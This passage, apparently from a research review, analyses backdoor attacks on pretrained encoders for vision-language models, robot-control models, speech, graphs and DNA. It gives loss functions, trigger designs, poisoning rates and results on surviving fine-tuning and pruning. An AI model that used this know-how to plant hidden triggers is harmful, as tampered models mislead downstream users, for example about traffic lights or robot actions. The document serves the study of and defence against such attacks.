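| POPE, adversarial version | 83.7 / 83.6 / 1.2 | 73.3 / 72.1 / 59.6 |

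Without the trigger, the tampered encoder lowered LLaVA's scores by four to five points in captioning and by almost nothing in question answering. A user without the clean version for comparison would be unlikely to notice the difference. Liu and Zhang summarise the LLaVA results as an average loss of 1.4 points on clean images and a 77.6% relative error on triggered ones. Their detailed figures, which include two more versions of POPE, give about 1.8 points and 86%.

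Much of LLaVA's remaining accuracy of about 35% on triggered questions comes from guessing. The model answered 54% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, little better than chance, and 15% of the open ones. MiniGPT-4 was already poor at these questions, so its small decline is not very informative.

### What the language model inherits

The language model in these tests has no backdoor of its own. Let $p$ be the connector and $m$ the language model, so that the answer to a question $q$ about an image $x$ is $m(p(f(x)), q)$. If the tampered encoder gives a triggered image nearly the same vectors as the target, then

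$$f'(T(x)) \approx f(r) \quad\Rightarrow\quad m\big(p(f'(T(x))),\, q\big) \approx m\big(p(f(r)),\, q\big) \quad \text{for every question } q.$$

The model gives roughly the answer it would give if the user had uploaded the target image, which explains why the false answers are fluent and consistent across several questions. In one of Liu and Zhang's examples, a user asks LLaVA-1.5-13B about an image of a street with a red traffic light. With the trigger in the image, the model describes a clear, tree-lined road and answers that the car can keep its speed and can turn left immediately.

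It also limits what the attacker can control. The attacker chooses a target image, but the language model's ordinary training determines what it writes about that image. If the model would refuse to discuss the target image, it should also refuse when the backdoor is triggered.

Liu and Zhang's untargeted version pushes each triggered image's vectors away from their normal position and from one another, without making them imitate any real image. LLaVA's caption scores fell to between 0.4 and 2.4, and its accuracy on GQA and VQAv2 fell to 0.5% or less. Some of its answers were fragments such as "The word", and one was a string of repeated letters.

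A backdoor in the connector or language model works differently from one in the encoder. In *ProjLens* (2026), researchers trained only the connector on poisoned examples, and the model then added a fixed sentence to an otherwise legitimate answer when the trigger was present. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision Language Models from Domain Shift* (2025) warns that a trigger learned during instruction tuning, when developers train the model on example requests and answers, may not work if the user's instructions differ from the attacker's. BadVision's trigger should not have this weakness, because it acts before the question reaches the language model.

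*Under the Skin* (2026) describes the reverse case, where the language model has a backdoor with a text trigger and the vision encoder is clean. An attacker can then design an image that the clean encoder turns into vectors resembling those of the trigger text. Replacing the encoder would remove BadVision's backdoor but not this one.

### Which parts were trained, and in what order

Liu and Zhang consider two scenarios. In one, a developer downloads a tampered encoder and builds a new vision-language model on it. In the other, the attacker publishes a finished model that contains the tampered encoder. Their experiments fit the second scenario better, because they apparently put the tampered encoder into models whose other parts had already learned to use the clean one. They describe no training of the connector or language model after altering the encoder, and *BackdoorIDS* likewise describes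 BadVision as joining a backdoored encoder to a clean Vicuna.

This weakens the claim that models inherit the backdoor, because no other part of the model was adapted to the tampered encoder. The test resembles zero-shot use of CLIP more than the training of a new classifier. A connector trained afterwards would probably still pass on the backdoor. In the CLIP case, the tampered encoder's vectors for clean images have an average similarity of 0.95 to the originals, so the connector would learn almost the same conversion as it would with the original encoder, and clean training data contain no triggered images that could correct it. But the vectors for triggered images have a similarity of only about 0.85 to the target's, and a newly trained connector might respond differently to the remaining difference.

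Liu and Zhang also moved the backdoored CLIP encoder from LLaVA-1.5-7B to LLaVA-1.5-13B without further backdoor training. The attack succeeded on all 2,000 COCO images tested, and no clean image triggered it. This is a narrow test of transfer because the larger model has the same architecture and differs mainly in its language model, but it does show that the backdoor does not depend on one language model. Another attack, which changes the connector and language model, had to be repeated for the larger model, where it succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 86% on the smaller one.

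In a separate test, they did fine-tune the encoder, though only for three passes over 30,000 clean Flickr photographs, and the attack still succeeded about 94% of the time. Wang, Cai and colleagues compared repair methods and found that plain fine-tuning on far more clean data considerably weakened BadVision in a smaller CLIP encoder. Their results independently confirm that the encoder attack works, but not that a model that writes text inherits the backdoor, because they measured classification.

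### Poisoning the vision part or the language model

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VisualTrap*, compared backdoors in different parts of the same model. They studied agents that operate a phone or computer by looking at screenshots. These agents must locate a button or text field from a description, and developers train this skill before adapting the agent to particular tasks. To this training data, they added poisoned examples equal to 10% of its size. In each one, they placed a small patch of noise somewhere on the screen and labeled it as the correct location, whatever the description asked for.

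They trained two versions on this data, one with the language model frozen and the other with the vision part frozen. They then adapted both to new tasks with clean data, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The table shows the percentage of times the agent chose the location of the patch.

| Test | Qwen2-VL-2B, vision part poisoned | Qwen2-VL-2B, language model poisoned | Qwen2-VL-7B, vision part poisoned | Qwen2-VL-7B, language model poisoned |
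|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before clean adaptation | 93.8 | 77.2 | 95.9 | 88.4 |
| After it, phone tasks | 74.3–75.4 | 8.8–16.8 | 82.5–90.7 | 50.0–60.9 |
| After it, web tasks | 84.2–91.5 | 14.3–53.0 | 97.2–98.6 | 79.1–82.9 |

Agents without a backdoor chose that location at most 6% of the time. The backdoor in the vision part survived much better, especially in the smaller model, but Ye and colleagues do not state which parts the clean adaptation changed. If it changed only the language model, as is common with LoRA, the backdoor survived because the vision part was not trained. They did not test full fine-tuning, which they acknowledge might remove the backdoor.

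The experiment also shows that a backdoored vision encoder can do more than imitate a single image. The language model stayed frozen during the poisoning, so the encoder had to learn an output that an unmodified language model would treat as a match for any description. Unlike BadVision, this attack requires the attacker's data to influence training that runs through the language model.

### Robot-control models

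A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction, such as "pick up the can", and outputs a robot arm's next movement. *BadVLA* (2025) presents an untargeted backdoor for these models. The researchers first trained the part that processes images, $f'$, to reduce

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert f'(x_i) - f(x_i)\rVert^2 \;-\; \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert f'(T(x_i)) - f'(x_i)\rVert^2.$$

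The first term keeps clean images near their original vectors, and the second pushes triggered images away from them. The positive number $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The researchers then froze this part and trained other parts of the model only on clean demonstrations. These parts were never trained on vectors like those of triggered images, so the trigger made the arm drift off course.

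Unlike BadVision, *BadVLA* trained the later parts of the model after the tampering. Without this second stage, the robot failed every task even when there was no trigger. *BadVLA* is therefore better evidence that a model trained on clean data can inherit a backdoor from a frozen component, although the attacker did that training.

Most of the results, however, concern tampering with the connector, the layer that converts the encoder's output. In OpenVLA, the researchers changed only this layer. The robot then completed 93% to 100% of its simulated tasks without the trigger and at most 5% with it. SpatialVLA was the only model in which they also altered the encoder. On three simple tasks, the altered model succeeded 70% of the time without the trigger and never with it, while the untampered model succeeded 70% to 80% of the time without the trigger. The SpatialVLA rates are all multiples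 of ten, which suggests that the researchers ran few trials.

The OpenVLA backdoor also survived further fine-tuning on new groups of tasks. The reported attack success rates of 71% to 100% understate how well it survived, because the formula multiplies the drop in performance caused by the trigger by the share of an untampered model's performance that the backdoored model retains without the trigger. In the 71% case, the robot completed none of the new tasks with the trigger and 70% without it, compared with 98.3% for an untampered model. The paper does not specify whether this fine-tuning updated the tampered layer.

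Attackers can also make a robot perform a chosen action, but the experiments showing this involved poisoning the robot's own training. *AttackVLA* (2025) uses demonstrations with both an image trigger and a text trigger to teach a long sequence of movements, and includes tests on physical robots. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) poisoned 1% of the demonstrations for a version of OpenVLA. On one group of simulated tasks, the robot carried out the attacker's action 86.4% of the time when the trigger was present and completed 95.2% of its normal tasks. A robot with BadVision's encoder might instead act as if the target scene were in front of it, but none of these experiments tested that.

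## Speech encoders

Liu and Zhang never trained a new connector on their tampered vision encoder, so their results don't show whether a connector trained on clean data would still pass the backdoor on. Speech researchers have tested this. Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Speech Language Models*, poisoned the parts of a speech system separately and found that training the later parts on clean data can stop a targeted backdoor completely. Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026), in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, planted an untargeted backdoor in speech encoders that damaged performance on all nine tasks they tried.

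### How speech encoders learn and how people use them

Most of this work uses wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, from Facebook, and WavLM, from Microsoft. All three learn from unlabelled recordings by filling in hidden parts. wav2vec 2.0 combines this masking with contrastive learning by picking out the true content of a hidden stretch from false alternatives. HuBERT learns from short slices of audio, called frames, that have first been sorted into clusters of similar sounds. It predicts which cluster each hidden frame belongs to. WavLM learns similarly.

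For HuBERT and WavLM, let $\tilde{X}$ be a partly hidden recording, $o_t$ the encoder's vector for frame $t$ and $e_c$ a vector that stands for cluster $c$. The predicted probability of cluster $c$ is

$$p(c \mid \tilde{X}, t) = \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(A o_t, e_c)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{c'} \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(A o_t, e_{c'})/\tau\big)}$$

where $A$ is a learned matrix and the temperature $\tau$ is 0.1. Training raises the probability of the correct cluster. The fraction has the same form as the one in SimCLR's loss, with clusters in place of other images. Users need only the encoder, and developers often keep $A$ and the cluster vectors private. An attacker who wants to continue the original training therefore has to find substitutes for them.

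To recognise a speaker or an emotion, users normally train a small model, called a task head, on the encoder's output. Many task heads use a weighted sum of the outputs of all the encoder's layers. This is the standard method in SUPERB, a widely used collection of speech tasks, and it keeps the encoder frozen. For transcription, users commonly retrain the encoder as well.

Yun and colleagues write that people do not usually retrain the whole encoder for tasks other than transcription, but it does happen, at least in research. *Rethinking Speech Foundation Model Fine-tuning* (2026) compares methods for adapting nine versions of the three encoders to recognise intents, emotions and speakers, and some of these methods retrain the entire network.

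### Poisoning a speech system part by part

Fortier and colleagues used a modified version of SpeechLLM, which responds to written instructions about a recording. WavLM turns the recording into vectors, and a three-layer connector converts them into input for TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters that writes the answer. Training updates the connector and the last 15 of WavLM's 24 layers. TinyLlama's original weights stay frozen, but training adds low-rank corrections to them (LoRA).

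The trigger was a typewriter click lasting about a fifth of a second. The attacker added it to up to 10% of the labelled training recordings and changed their labels to "angry" for emotion, "female" for gender, 25 for age and "This is a malicious sentence." for transcription. A single click was enough for the first three tasks, but the transcription attack worked only when clicks recurred throughout the recording. The success rates count only recordings whose correct answer differs from the attacker's target.

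When the whole system was trained on poisoned data, the attack succeeded 99.2% of the time for transcription and 93.7% for emotion, according to the paper's revised 2026 version. To test transfer, Fortier and colleagues took the encoder out of the poisoned system, froze it and trained the connector and the LoRA corrections on clean data. The success rate then fell to 0% for transcription, and the attacks on gender and age also failed. For emotion, the success rate was still 63.5%.

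The paper's first version, from 2025, has the same transcription results but much higher emotion results, with 99.3% for the fully poisoned system and 99.9% for the reused encoder. The backdoor transferred to the emotion task in both versions, but it is unclear how strongly.

The first version's figures for the other combinations help locate the backdoor. A system without a backdoor labels about 14% of non-angry recordings as "angry".

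| What learned from poisoned data | What happened to the other parts | Transcription | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, connector and LoRA | – | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| Connector and LoRA | Clean encoder, frozen | 91.0 | 93.1 |
| Encoder and LoRA | Clean connector, frozen | 98.7 | 95.9 |
| Encoder and connector | Clean LoRA, frozen | 97.2 | 100.0 |
| Encoder only | Clean and frozen | 95.9 | 100.0 |
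| Connector only | Clean and frozen | 59.0 | 95.9 |
| LoRA only | Clean and frozen | 0.0 | 49.6 |
| Encoder, taken from the fully poisoned system and frozen | Trained on clean data | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| Connector, taken from the fully poisoned system and frozen | Trained on clean data | 0.0 | 19.1 |
| LoRA, taken from the fully poisoned system and frozen | Trained on clean data | 0.0 | 17.2 |

The encoder can carry a targeted transcription backdoor on its own. When only the encoder was trained on poisoned data, a clean connector and language model turned its output vectors into the attacker's sentence 95.9% of the time. However, this encoder had learned to exploit that particular connector.

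The encoder reused in the transfer test had been backdoored together with the connector and the LoRA corrections. Some of the backdoor may have been in those two parts, which the researchers then replaced. A fairer test of what an encoder can pass on would attach a new connector to the encoder that was backdoored alone, but the table doesn't include this test.

### Why the backdoor transferred only for emotion

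Fortier and colleagues think that training the connector on clean data realigns the vectors that reach the language model, and they support this with measurements of cosine similarity. If so, the encoder may still respond to the click, but the new connector converts its output into vectors close to those for ordinary speech. The measurements are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, because the LoRA corrections were also trained on clean data in the same test and could have contributed.

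One hypothesis is that emotion behaves differently because clean training teaches the new parts to write "angry" but never "This is a malicious sentence." To get that sentence from a new connector, the encoder would have to imitate the sound of someone saying it. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because clean training also teaches the system to write "female" and to give ages, and those attacks failed too.

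The 0% success rate for transcription counts only outputs that match the attacker's sentence exactly, so a trigger that garbled the transcript would also score zero. The result shows that the targeted backdoor did not transfer, but the click could still have corrupted transcripts in other ways.

The attacker backdoored this encoder through labelled training after its self-supervised pre-training, and did not try to give triggered recordings the same vectors as a chosen recording, as BadEncoder and BadVision do for images. Speech encoders backdoored by matching vectors might pass on a targeted backdoor more reliably, and the transcription result does not rule this out.

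Fortier and colleagues also repeated the attack on the whole system with HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper, with success rates of 91% to 94% for transcription and about 99% for emotion recognition. Whisper's encoder is not self-supervised, because it learned from recordings paired with text. In *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning*, Huang, Xie and Zhang (2026) also poisoned the training of emotion recognisers, and they report that self-supervised representations pick up triggers particularly easily. Both groups poisoned the finished system's training data, so their results do not show that a backdoor transfers from an encoder to a clean system.

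### Retraining the poisoned encoder

In the first version of their paper, Fortier and colleagues also tested whether further training on clean data removes the emotion backdoor from the reused encoder. They retrained either the last 15 layers or all 24. The training data was either the original dataset, CREMA-D, in which actors read set sentences in six emotions, or IEMOCAP, which includes improvised scenes. The table gives success rates in per cent.

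| Clean fine-tuning | Tested on CREMA-D | Tested on IEMOCAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 43.6 |
| CREMA-D, last 15 layers | 95.4 | 15.4 |
| CREMA-D, all layers | 19.1 | 11.5 |
| IEMOCAP, last 15 layers | 16.1 | 11.4 |
| IEMOCAP, all layers | 20.6 | 13.9 |
| System without a backdoor | 13.8 | 13.2 |

The second row is surprising because retraining the last 15 layers of the encoder on clean recordings left the backdoor almost intact, even though the poisoned training had changed only those layers. Retraining the nine earlier layers as well removed it. Perhaps the later layers respond to the click only after the original early layers have processed it. The backdoor in Yao and colleagues' face-recognition network also failed once retraining included the earlier layers.

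Retraining the last 15 layers on a new dataset was enough to remove the backdoor. This agrees with the pattern in image encoders, where fine-tuning tends to remove more of a backdoor when the new task requires larger changes. However, each figure seems to come from a single run, and clean accuracy varied a good deal between set-ups.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that the attack does not transfer when someone reuses the poisoned encoder on new data. But they retrained the encoder in every test that adapted the system to IEMOCAP, so these tests don't show whether the attack would transfer if the encoder were frozen. The 43.6% attack success rate in the first row comes from a system that had not been trained on IEMOCAP. That system recognised only 20% of the emotions correctly, barely above chance for six classes, so the 43.6% is hard to interpret.

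The effect of clean fine-tuning on backdoors also varies between larger speech models. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) tested backdoors that respond to one person's natural voice, so the attacker doesn't need to add a sound. Clean fine-tuning removed the backdoor from a medium-sized Whisper model but only weakened one in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a language model that accepts audio directly. In Whisper, part of the backdoor was in the encoder. Copying one late encoder layer from a backdoored model into a differently trained one produced the attacker's output for 12 of 16 recordings that had not produced it before. Neither model is a self-supervised encoder, so these results are only indirectly relevant here.

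### An everyday sound that spoils nine tasks

Yun and colleagues assumed an attacker who does not know the downstream task and has no access to the encoder's pre-training data. This attacker cannot choose a target label in advance, so they aim only to make the system fail. When a recording contains the trigger, the encoder should output nearly the same uninformative vector whatever else is in the recording. The triggers were ordinary sounds (a siren, a barking dog, a flute and an oboe) that could start at any point in the recording.

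The experiments used backdoored copies of the smaller versions of HuBERT and WavLM, which have 95 million parameters, and adapted them to nine tasks with clean data. The table shows the results for HuBERT with the siren as the trigger. Each cell gives the result without the trigger and then with it.

| Task | Measure | Clean encoder | Backdoored encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Word errors, % | 11.4 → 14.4 | 11.4 → 98.4 |
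| Phoneme recognition | Phoneme errors, % | 5.6 → 8.2 | 5.4 → 99.8 |
| Keyword spotting | Accuracy, % | 95.7 → 93.3 | 94.3 → 28.0 |
| Intent classification | Accuracy, % | 98.1 → 95.5 | 98.2 → 6.6 |
| Translation into German | BLEU score | 15.9 → 14.2 | 15.9 → 0.9 |
| Emotion recognition | Accuracy, % | 62.0 → 61.2 | 61.3 → 34.7 |
| Speaker identification | Accuracy, % | 81.9 → 79.1 | 76.9 → 0.7 |
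| Speaker verification | Equal error rate, % | 5.8 → 6.1 | 5.5 → 31.3 |
| Who speaks when (diarization) | Error rate, % | 6.3 → 6.8 | 6.6 → 25.3 |

BLEU measures how closely a translation matches one written by a person, and higher is better. The equal error rate is a speaker verification system's error rate at the threshold where it accepts impostors at the same rate as it rejects genuine speakers. Guessing would give 50%.

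With a clean encoder, the siren worsened scores by at most three points on any task, so nearly all the damage comes from the backdoor rather than the siren itself. The attack made transcription, phoneme recognition, translation and speaker identification fail almost completely. Speaker verification became much worse but stayed better than chance. The other three sounds raised the verification error rate only to 16–19%.

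Yun and colleagues describe performance without the trigger as preserved. This is true of most tasks, but speaker identification lost 5 points with the siren backdoor and 8 to 12 with the others. A user who compared the tampered encoder with the original on that task might notice the drop.

The results for WavLM were similar. With the siren, 98.7% of the transcribed words were wrong, and accuracy was 4.7% on intent classification and 3.1% on speaker identification.

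For most tasks, the attack also depended on altering an intermediate layer of the encoder. When Yun and colleagues altered only the output of HuBERT's last layer, the trigger still caused a 96.2% word error rate in transcription, but speaker identification accuracy stayed at 74.3% and the error rate for speaker verification was only 7.3%. Task heads that use a weighted sum of all the layers can still get useful information from the earlier ones, whereas changing an intermediate layer affects every layer after it. Whether a backdoor in a speech encoder transfers can therefore depend on which layers a user's task head uses, even if the encoder stays frozen.

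The attack also worked over the air. The researchers played 204 recordings from a loudspeaker one metre from a laptop's microphone, with and without a second loudspeaker playing the siren. The siren raised the backdoored system's word error rate from 17% to 83%. It also raised the clean system's rate from 15% to 25%, a larger effect than it had in digital files.

An everyday sound used as a trigger, such as an ambulance siren, could set off the backdoor by accident and reveal it. Yun and colleagues therefore tested a beep followed by a bark as a trigger. This sequence raised the word error rate to 82%, while the reverse order or either sound alone left it between 12% and 15%.

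### How much end-to-end fine-tuning removed

Yun and colleagues say that their backdoors survive "fine-tuning," by which they mean any adaptation to a new task. Eight of the nine tasks follow SUPERB's recipes, which train only the task head, so those results show that the backdoor transfers from a frozen encoder.

Transcription is a harder test of whether the backdoor survives, because training for it usually updates the encoder too. After 25,000 training steps on ten hours of labelled speech, the siren trigger still caused a word error rate of 98.4%. By comparison, BadEncoder's backdoor in a small image encoder had mostly disappeared after one pass over clean data.

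The backdoor weakened when the researchers trained much longer and with more labelled speech. They ran 80,000 larger steps, which took about 12.8 times as long as the usual recipe, and varied the labelled speech from 10 to 100 hours. With at least 80 hours, word errors with the trigger fell below 20%, not far above the 14.4% that the siren caused with a clean encoder. Using about 200 hours of unlabelled speech to plant the backdoor, instead of about 100, restored part of the backdoor's effect against users with up to 60 hours of labelled speech, but not against users with much more.

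Shen and colleagues similarly found that training on a large amount of clean text eventually disables a backdoor in BERT. For speech, this remedy is realistic mainly for transcription, because other tasks rarely have as much labelled data. *Rethinking Speech Foundation Model Fine-tuning* indicates that retraining the whole encoder is also feasible for tasks with less data, but Yun and colleagues did not test whether this would remove their backdoor on those tasks.

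Less demanding remedies did not work well. Pruning the 60% of neurons that respond most strongly to the trigger lowered the word error rate on speech with the siren from 98.4% to 37.3%, but doubled the rate on clean speech to 23.4%. Deleting a share of the audio frames before transcription left the attack fully effective.

### An attack borrowed from language models

Yun and colleagues found no earlier attack on speech encoders that worked under comparable restrictions, so they adapted an attack that Shen and colleagues had designed for BERT. The attack trains the tampered encoder to match a clean copy on ordinary inputs and to output a fixed vector when the trigger is present. Yun and colleagues searched for the best layer, loss function and balance between these two aims, then tested the attack on transcription. The figures are word error rates in per cent.

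| Input | Clean encoder | Adapted language attack | Yun and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the trigger | 11.4 | 14.2 | 11.4 |
| With the trigger | 14.4 | 59.4 | 98.4 |

The adapted attack did less damage with the trigger than the paper's own attack, and it also made the encoder noticeably worse without the trigger. Even after tuning, no setting of the adapted attack did as well on both counts. This is the most direct evidence on whether a method that works on language encoders also works on speech encoders, and here it worked poorly. A method's success on BERT therefore does not show that a speech encoder is equally vulnerable to it.

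The adapted attack's trigger makes a transcription system get 59% of the words wrong, so Yun and colleagues go too far in calling the attack "ineffective". The attack was far from reliable, but the encoder did learn a backdoor that affected the finished system. The comparison covers only transcription, so it doesn't show how the adapted attack would have done on other tasks, such as speaker identification.

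The reasons they give do not explain why Shen and colleagues' method did worse. One is that attacks on language models usually assume access to the pre-training data, but they chose this method because it does not need data that a speech attacker lacks. They also say they could not apply NeuBA, the other well-known attack on BERT, directly to speech encoders, because it continues the original pre-training and developers do not publish all the parts this requires. But their own attack on speech encoders replaces the missing parts with approximations and works almost as well as with the originals, so the same approximations might have made NeuBA usable.

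Yun and colleagues' own attack resembles NeuBA. Both continue the encoder's ordinary training on clean inputs while tying the trigger to a fixed vector. The comparison may therefore reflect how each attack keeps the encoder useful more than a difference between speech and language. Continuing the original training worked better here than matching a clean copy of the encoder, and Yun and colleagues report that other ways of preserving clean performance were also less effective in their attack. However, BadEncoder matches a clean copy with images and loses almost no accuracy, so the method is not poor in general. Yun and colleagues leave the cause to future work.

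### Targeted and untargeted backdoors compared

The findings of the two main studies seem to conflict on whether a poisoned speech encoder endangers the systems that others build on it. In transcription, one backdoor failed completely after the later parts were trained on clean data, and the other ruined almost every word. The results probably differ mainly because the attackers had different goals.

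If the trigger makes an encoder output the same vector for every recording, any task head or connector gives the same answer every time, as with NeuBA. The system's accuracy on triggered recordings cannot exceed the share of the most common answer. Training those later components on clean data cannot help, because the vector contains no information about the recording. Real encoders only approximate this, which may be why some tasks in Yun and colleagues' tests kept part of their accuracy.

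For a targeted backdoor to work, the new connector must also turn the encoder's response to the trigger into the attacker's chosen output, and the attacker has no control over how it learns to do so. In Fortier and colleagues' system, a connector trained together with the poisoned encoder had learned that conversion, whereas one trained on clean data had no training signal for it.

The difference between connectors and task heads may also matter, but comparing the two studies cannot separate its effect from that of the attackers' different aims. Fortier and colleagues trained a connector and LoRA corrections, which can adjust to the encoder in more ways than most task heads can. Their attacker also poisoned labelled data for a whole system, while Yun and colleagues' attacker worked on the encoder directly and designed the backdoor to last. Putting Yun and colleagues' encoder into a speech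 language model and training a new connector on clean data would help separate the two effects. If the argument above is right, the trigger should still make the transcripts useless, but it should not make the model write a sentence the attacker chose.

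## Graphs, DNA, time series and medical images

In the speech experiments, making triggered recordings indistinguishable to an encoder was easier than making someone else's system produce a chosen output. The main attack on graph encoders relies on making triggered inputs indistinguishable and gives the attacker little control over the output. A graph is a set of items, called nodes, joined by links, such as scientific papers joined by citations. A graph encoder computes each node's vector by repeatedly combining it with its neighbours' vectors. It can also merge all the node vectors into one for the whole graph.

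### Graph encoders adapted with prompts

*Cross-Context Backdoor Attacks against Graph Prompt Learning* (Lyu, Qian and colleagues, 2024) presents CrossBA, an attack by someone who controls an encoder's pre-training but knows nothing about its later use. The encoder learns without labels, either by contrastive learning, which matches two altered copies of a graph, or by predicting which nodes are linked.

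Users then keep the encoder frozen and learn a prompt from a few labelled examples. In ProG, the prompt is a small artificial graph that the user attaches to every input. In GraphPrompt, it is a vector that reweights the node vectors before the encoder merges them.

BadEncoder's attacker needs a reference image of the target class. CrossBA's attacker has no target class in mind and uses the trigger itself as the reference. The trigger is a group of three linked nodes, attached to a randomly chosen node of the input. Let $G$ be a clean graph from the pre-training data $D$, $\Delta$ the trigger on its own, $G \oplus \Delta$ the graph with the trigger attached, and $f'$ the tampered encoder. The backdoor part of the loss is

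$$L_b = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{G \in D} \mathrm{sim}\big(f'(G \oplus \Delta),\, f'(\Delta)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{|D|}\sum_{G \in D} \mathrm{sim}\big(f'(G \oplus \Delta),\, f'(G)\big).$$

The first term pulls the vectors of all triggered graphs towards the vector of the trigger alone, and the second pushes each one away from the vector of its clean version. As in BadEncoder, a further term keeps the vectors of clean graphs close to those from a clean encoder. During training, the attacker alternates between updating the encoder and adjusting the trigger's nodes.

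As with NeuBA in BERT, the user's classifier assigns almost every triggered input to the same class, but the attacker cannot predict which class. Lyu and colleagues count a prediction as a success if it matches the class that the trigger's vector leads to. Their success rates therefore measure how consistently the trigger produces one class, not whether the attacker can choose it.

They tested five kinds of difference between pre-training and use, from a change in the data distribution to a change of task. In one test, they pre-trained the encoders on a network of products that people buy together and adapted them to classify papers in CiteSeer, a citation network with six subjects. The table shows the results for a graph attention network and a graph transformer. ProG-Meta is a version of ProG that adds meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly to new tasks. Each cell for an attack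 gives clean accuracy and then attack success rate, in per cent.

| Prompt method and encoder | Clean encoder, accuracy | CrossBA | GCBA, random cluster | GCBA, most distant cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProG, attention network | 74 | 76 / 100 | 24 / 100 | 20 / 0 |
| ProG, transformer | 83 | 83 / 100 | 40 / 100 | 42 / 100 |
| GraphPrompt, attention network | 72 | 76 / 100 | 75 / 85 | 77 / 71 |
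| GraphPrompt, transformer | 79 | 79 / 99 | 64 / 19 | 70 / 0 |
| ProG-Meta, attention network | 84 | 80 / 100 | 50 / 89 | 50 / 0 |
| ProG-Meta, transformer | 93 | 93 / 100 | 91 / 100 | 50 / 0 |

GCBA, an earlier attack on graph contrastive learning, ties the trigger to examples of a target class from the user's task, as BadEncoder does. Lyu and colleagues assume the attacker has no such examples, so they aimed GCBA at the centre of a cluster of pre-training vectors instead. Their comparison shows that GCBA is unreliable without the examples it was designed to use, but not how well it works with them.

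GCBA's success rates of 0% and 100% are also hard to interpret, because in many of these tests the attack had ruined the encoder. A classifier that assigns nearly every input to the same class will score close to 0% or 100% whether or not the trigger works. CrossBA's rates are more convincing because clean accuracy stayed high.

Across all five kinds of difference, CrossBA succeeded at least 85% of the time according to the paper's introduction and at least 87% according to its results section. Success rates were lowest when the task changed, such as from pre-training on whole graphs to classifying single nodes. Clean accuracy fell by at most 6 points. In a few tests, it was about 15 points higher with the tampered encoder than with the clean one, so some of these differences may be noise from adapting with few examples.

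Lyu and colleagues argue that prompts make the backdoor transfer more easily. They derive a bound of the form

$$L_b^{\text{user}} \le L_b^{\text{pre}} + 2\sqrt{d} + C,$$

where $L_b^{\text{pre}}$ and $L_b^{\text{user}}$ are the backdoor loss on the pre-training data and on the user's data, and $C$ is a constant. The quantity $d$ measures how differently the encoder represents triggered graphs from the two sources once the user has added the prompt. A prompt helps the user by making new graphs resemble the ones the encoder already handles well, and if it does the same for triggered graphs, $d$ falls and so does the bound.

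This makes the argument plausible but does not prove it. Users train prompts on clean graphs, and this training may not bring triggered graphs closer together. A bound can also fall without the loss falling. The proof assumes a simpler encoder than the ones in the experiments. A direct test would compare prompts with an ordinary classifier on the same frozen encoder, but all the experiments used prompts. The number of nodes in ProG's prompt made little difference to the attack.

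The only defence tested, PruneG, deletes links between nodes with dissimilar features, which should cut off an unusual trigger. CrossBA trains its trigger's nodes to resemble their neighbours, and still succeeded more than 70% of the time in all five settings. When the data changed from products to citations, CrossBA succeeded more than 90% of the time, while both versions of GCBA succeeded less than 50% of the time.

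The encoders in CrossBA's experiments had only two layers, and the graphs had between about 2,700 and 13,800 nodes, apart from a collection of 600 small enzyme graphs. No user retrained the encoder. CrossBA's results are therefore evidence about small, frozen graph encoders, and its high success rates are comparable to BadEncoder's on frozen image encoders.

### DNA models

Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Poisoning the Genome*, trained two kinds of DNA model from scratch on public genomes, a version of Evo 2 with 100 million parameters and GENERator, with 800 million. Both learn by predicting the next piece of a sequence, as generative language models do. The researchers measured what the models generated, not how a separate classifier responded to their vectors.

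The attacker in this study poisons the pre-training data with real DNA sequences in which a short trigger is followed by a long stretch of meaningless filler. The backdoor works if the model continues with that filler whenever its input contains the trigger. Two of the three triggers are based on natural patterns that help regulate genes (the TATA box and a binding site for the protein CTCF). The third is an artificial sequence that appears in none of the training genomes.

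When any of the three triggers followed a stretch of real DNA, the Evo 2 model produced the filler in all 50 test prompts for that trigger. Without a trigger, the poisoned models predicted real DNA about as well as a clean model.

For the TATA box, Koilakos and colleagues also tracked how the backdoor developed during training. The first column of the table gives the share of sequences used up to each point in training that were poisoned. The second is calculated from that share and the batch size.

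| Poisoned share so far (%) | Poisoned sequences so far | Triggered prompts that produced exactly the filler (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | about 1,000 | 0 |
| 0.69 | about 4,000 | 54 |
| 1.04 | about 9,000 | 96 |
| 1.39 | about 16,000 | 100 |

This is far more poison than the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to implant a gibberish backdoor in language models. Koilakos and colleagues attribute the difference to DNA's four-letter alphabet. Each letter carries little information, so the model needs many examples to distinguish the trigger from similar sequences that occur naturally.

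Other differences could also contribute. The Evo 2 model was much smaller than Souly and colleagues' smallest language model, and the test required an exact copy of the filler. The experiment also doesn't show whether the number of poisoned sequences or their share matters more, since both rose together in a single training run.

In GENERator, the CTCF trigger began to work at a poisoned share of 0.5% and worked fully at 0.8%. The artificial trigger began to work at 0.8%, and its effectiveness rose steeply above that. The TATA-box trigger did not work even at 2%.

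The explanation probably lies in how the two models divide up a sequence. Evo 2 processes single letters, while GENERator processes blocks of six. In GENERator, the TATA-box trigger consists of two blocks, and the second is the third most common block in the training data. The model encountered it about 31 million times, with about 27,000 of those followed by the filler. Koilakos and colleagues express this as a ratio:

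$$\rho = \frac{\text{poisoned examples of the trigger}}{\text{natural occurrences of its last block}}$$

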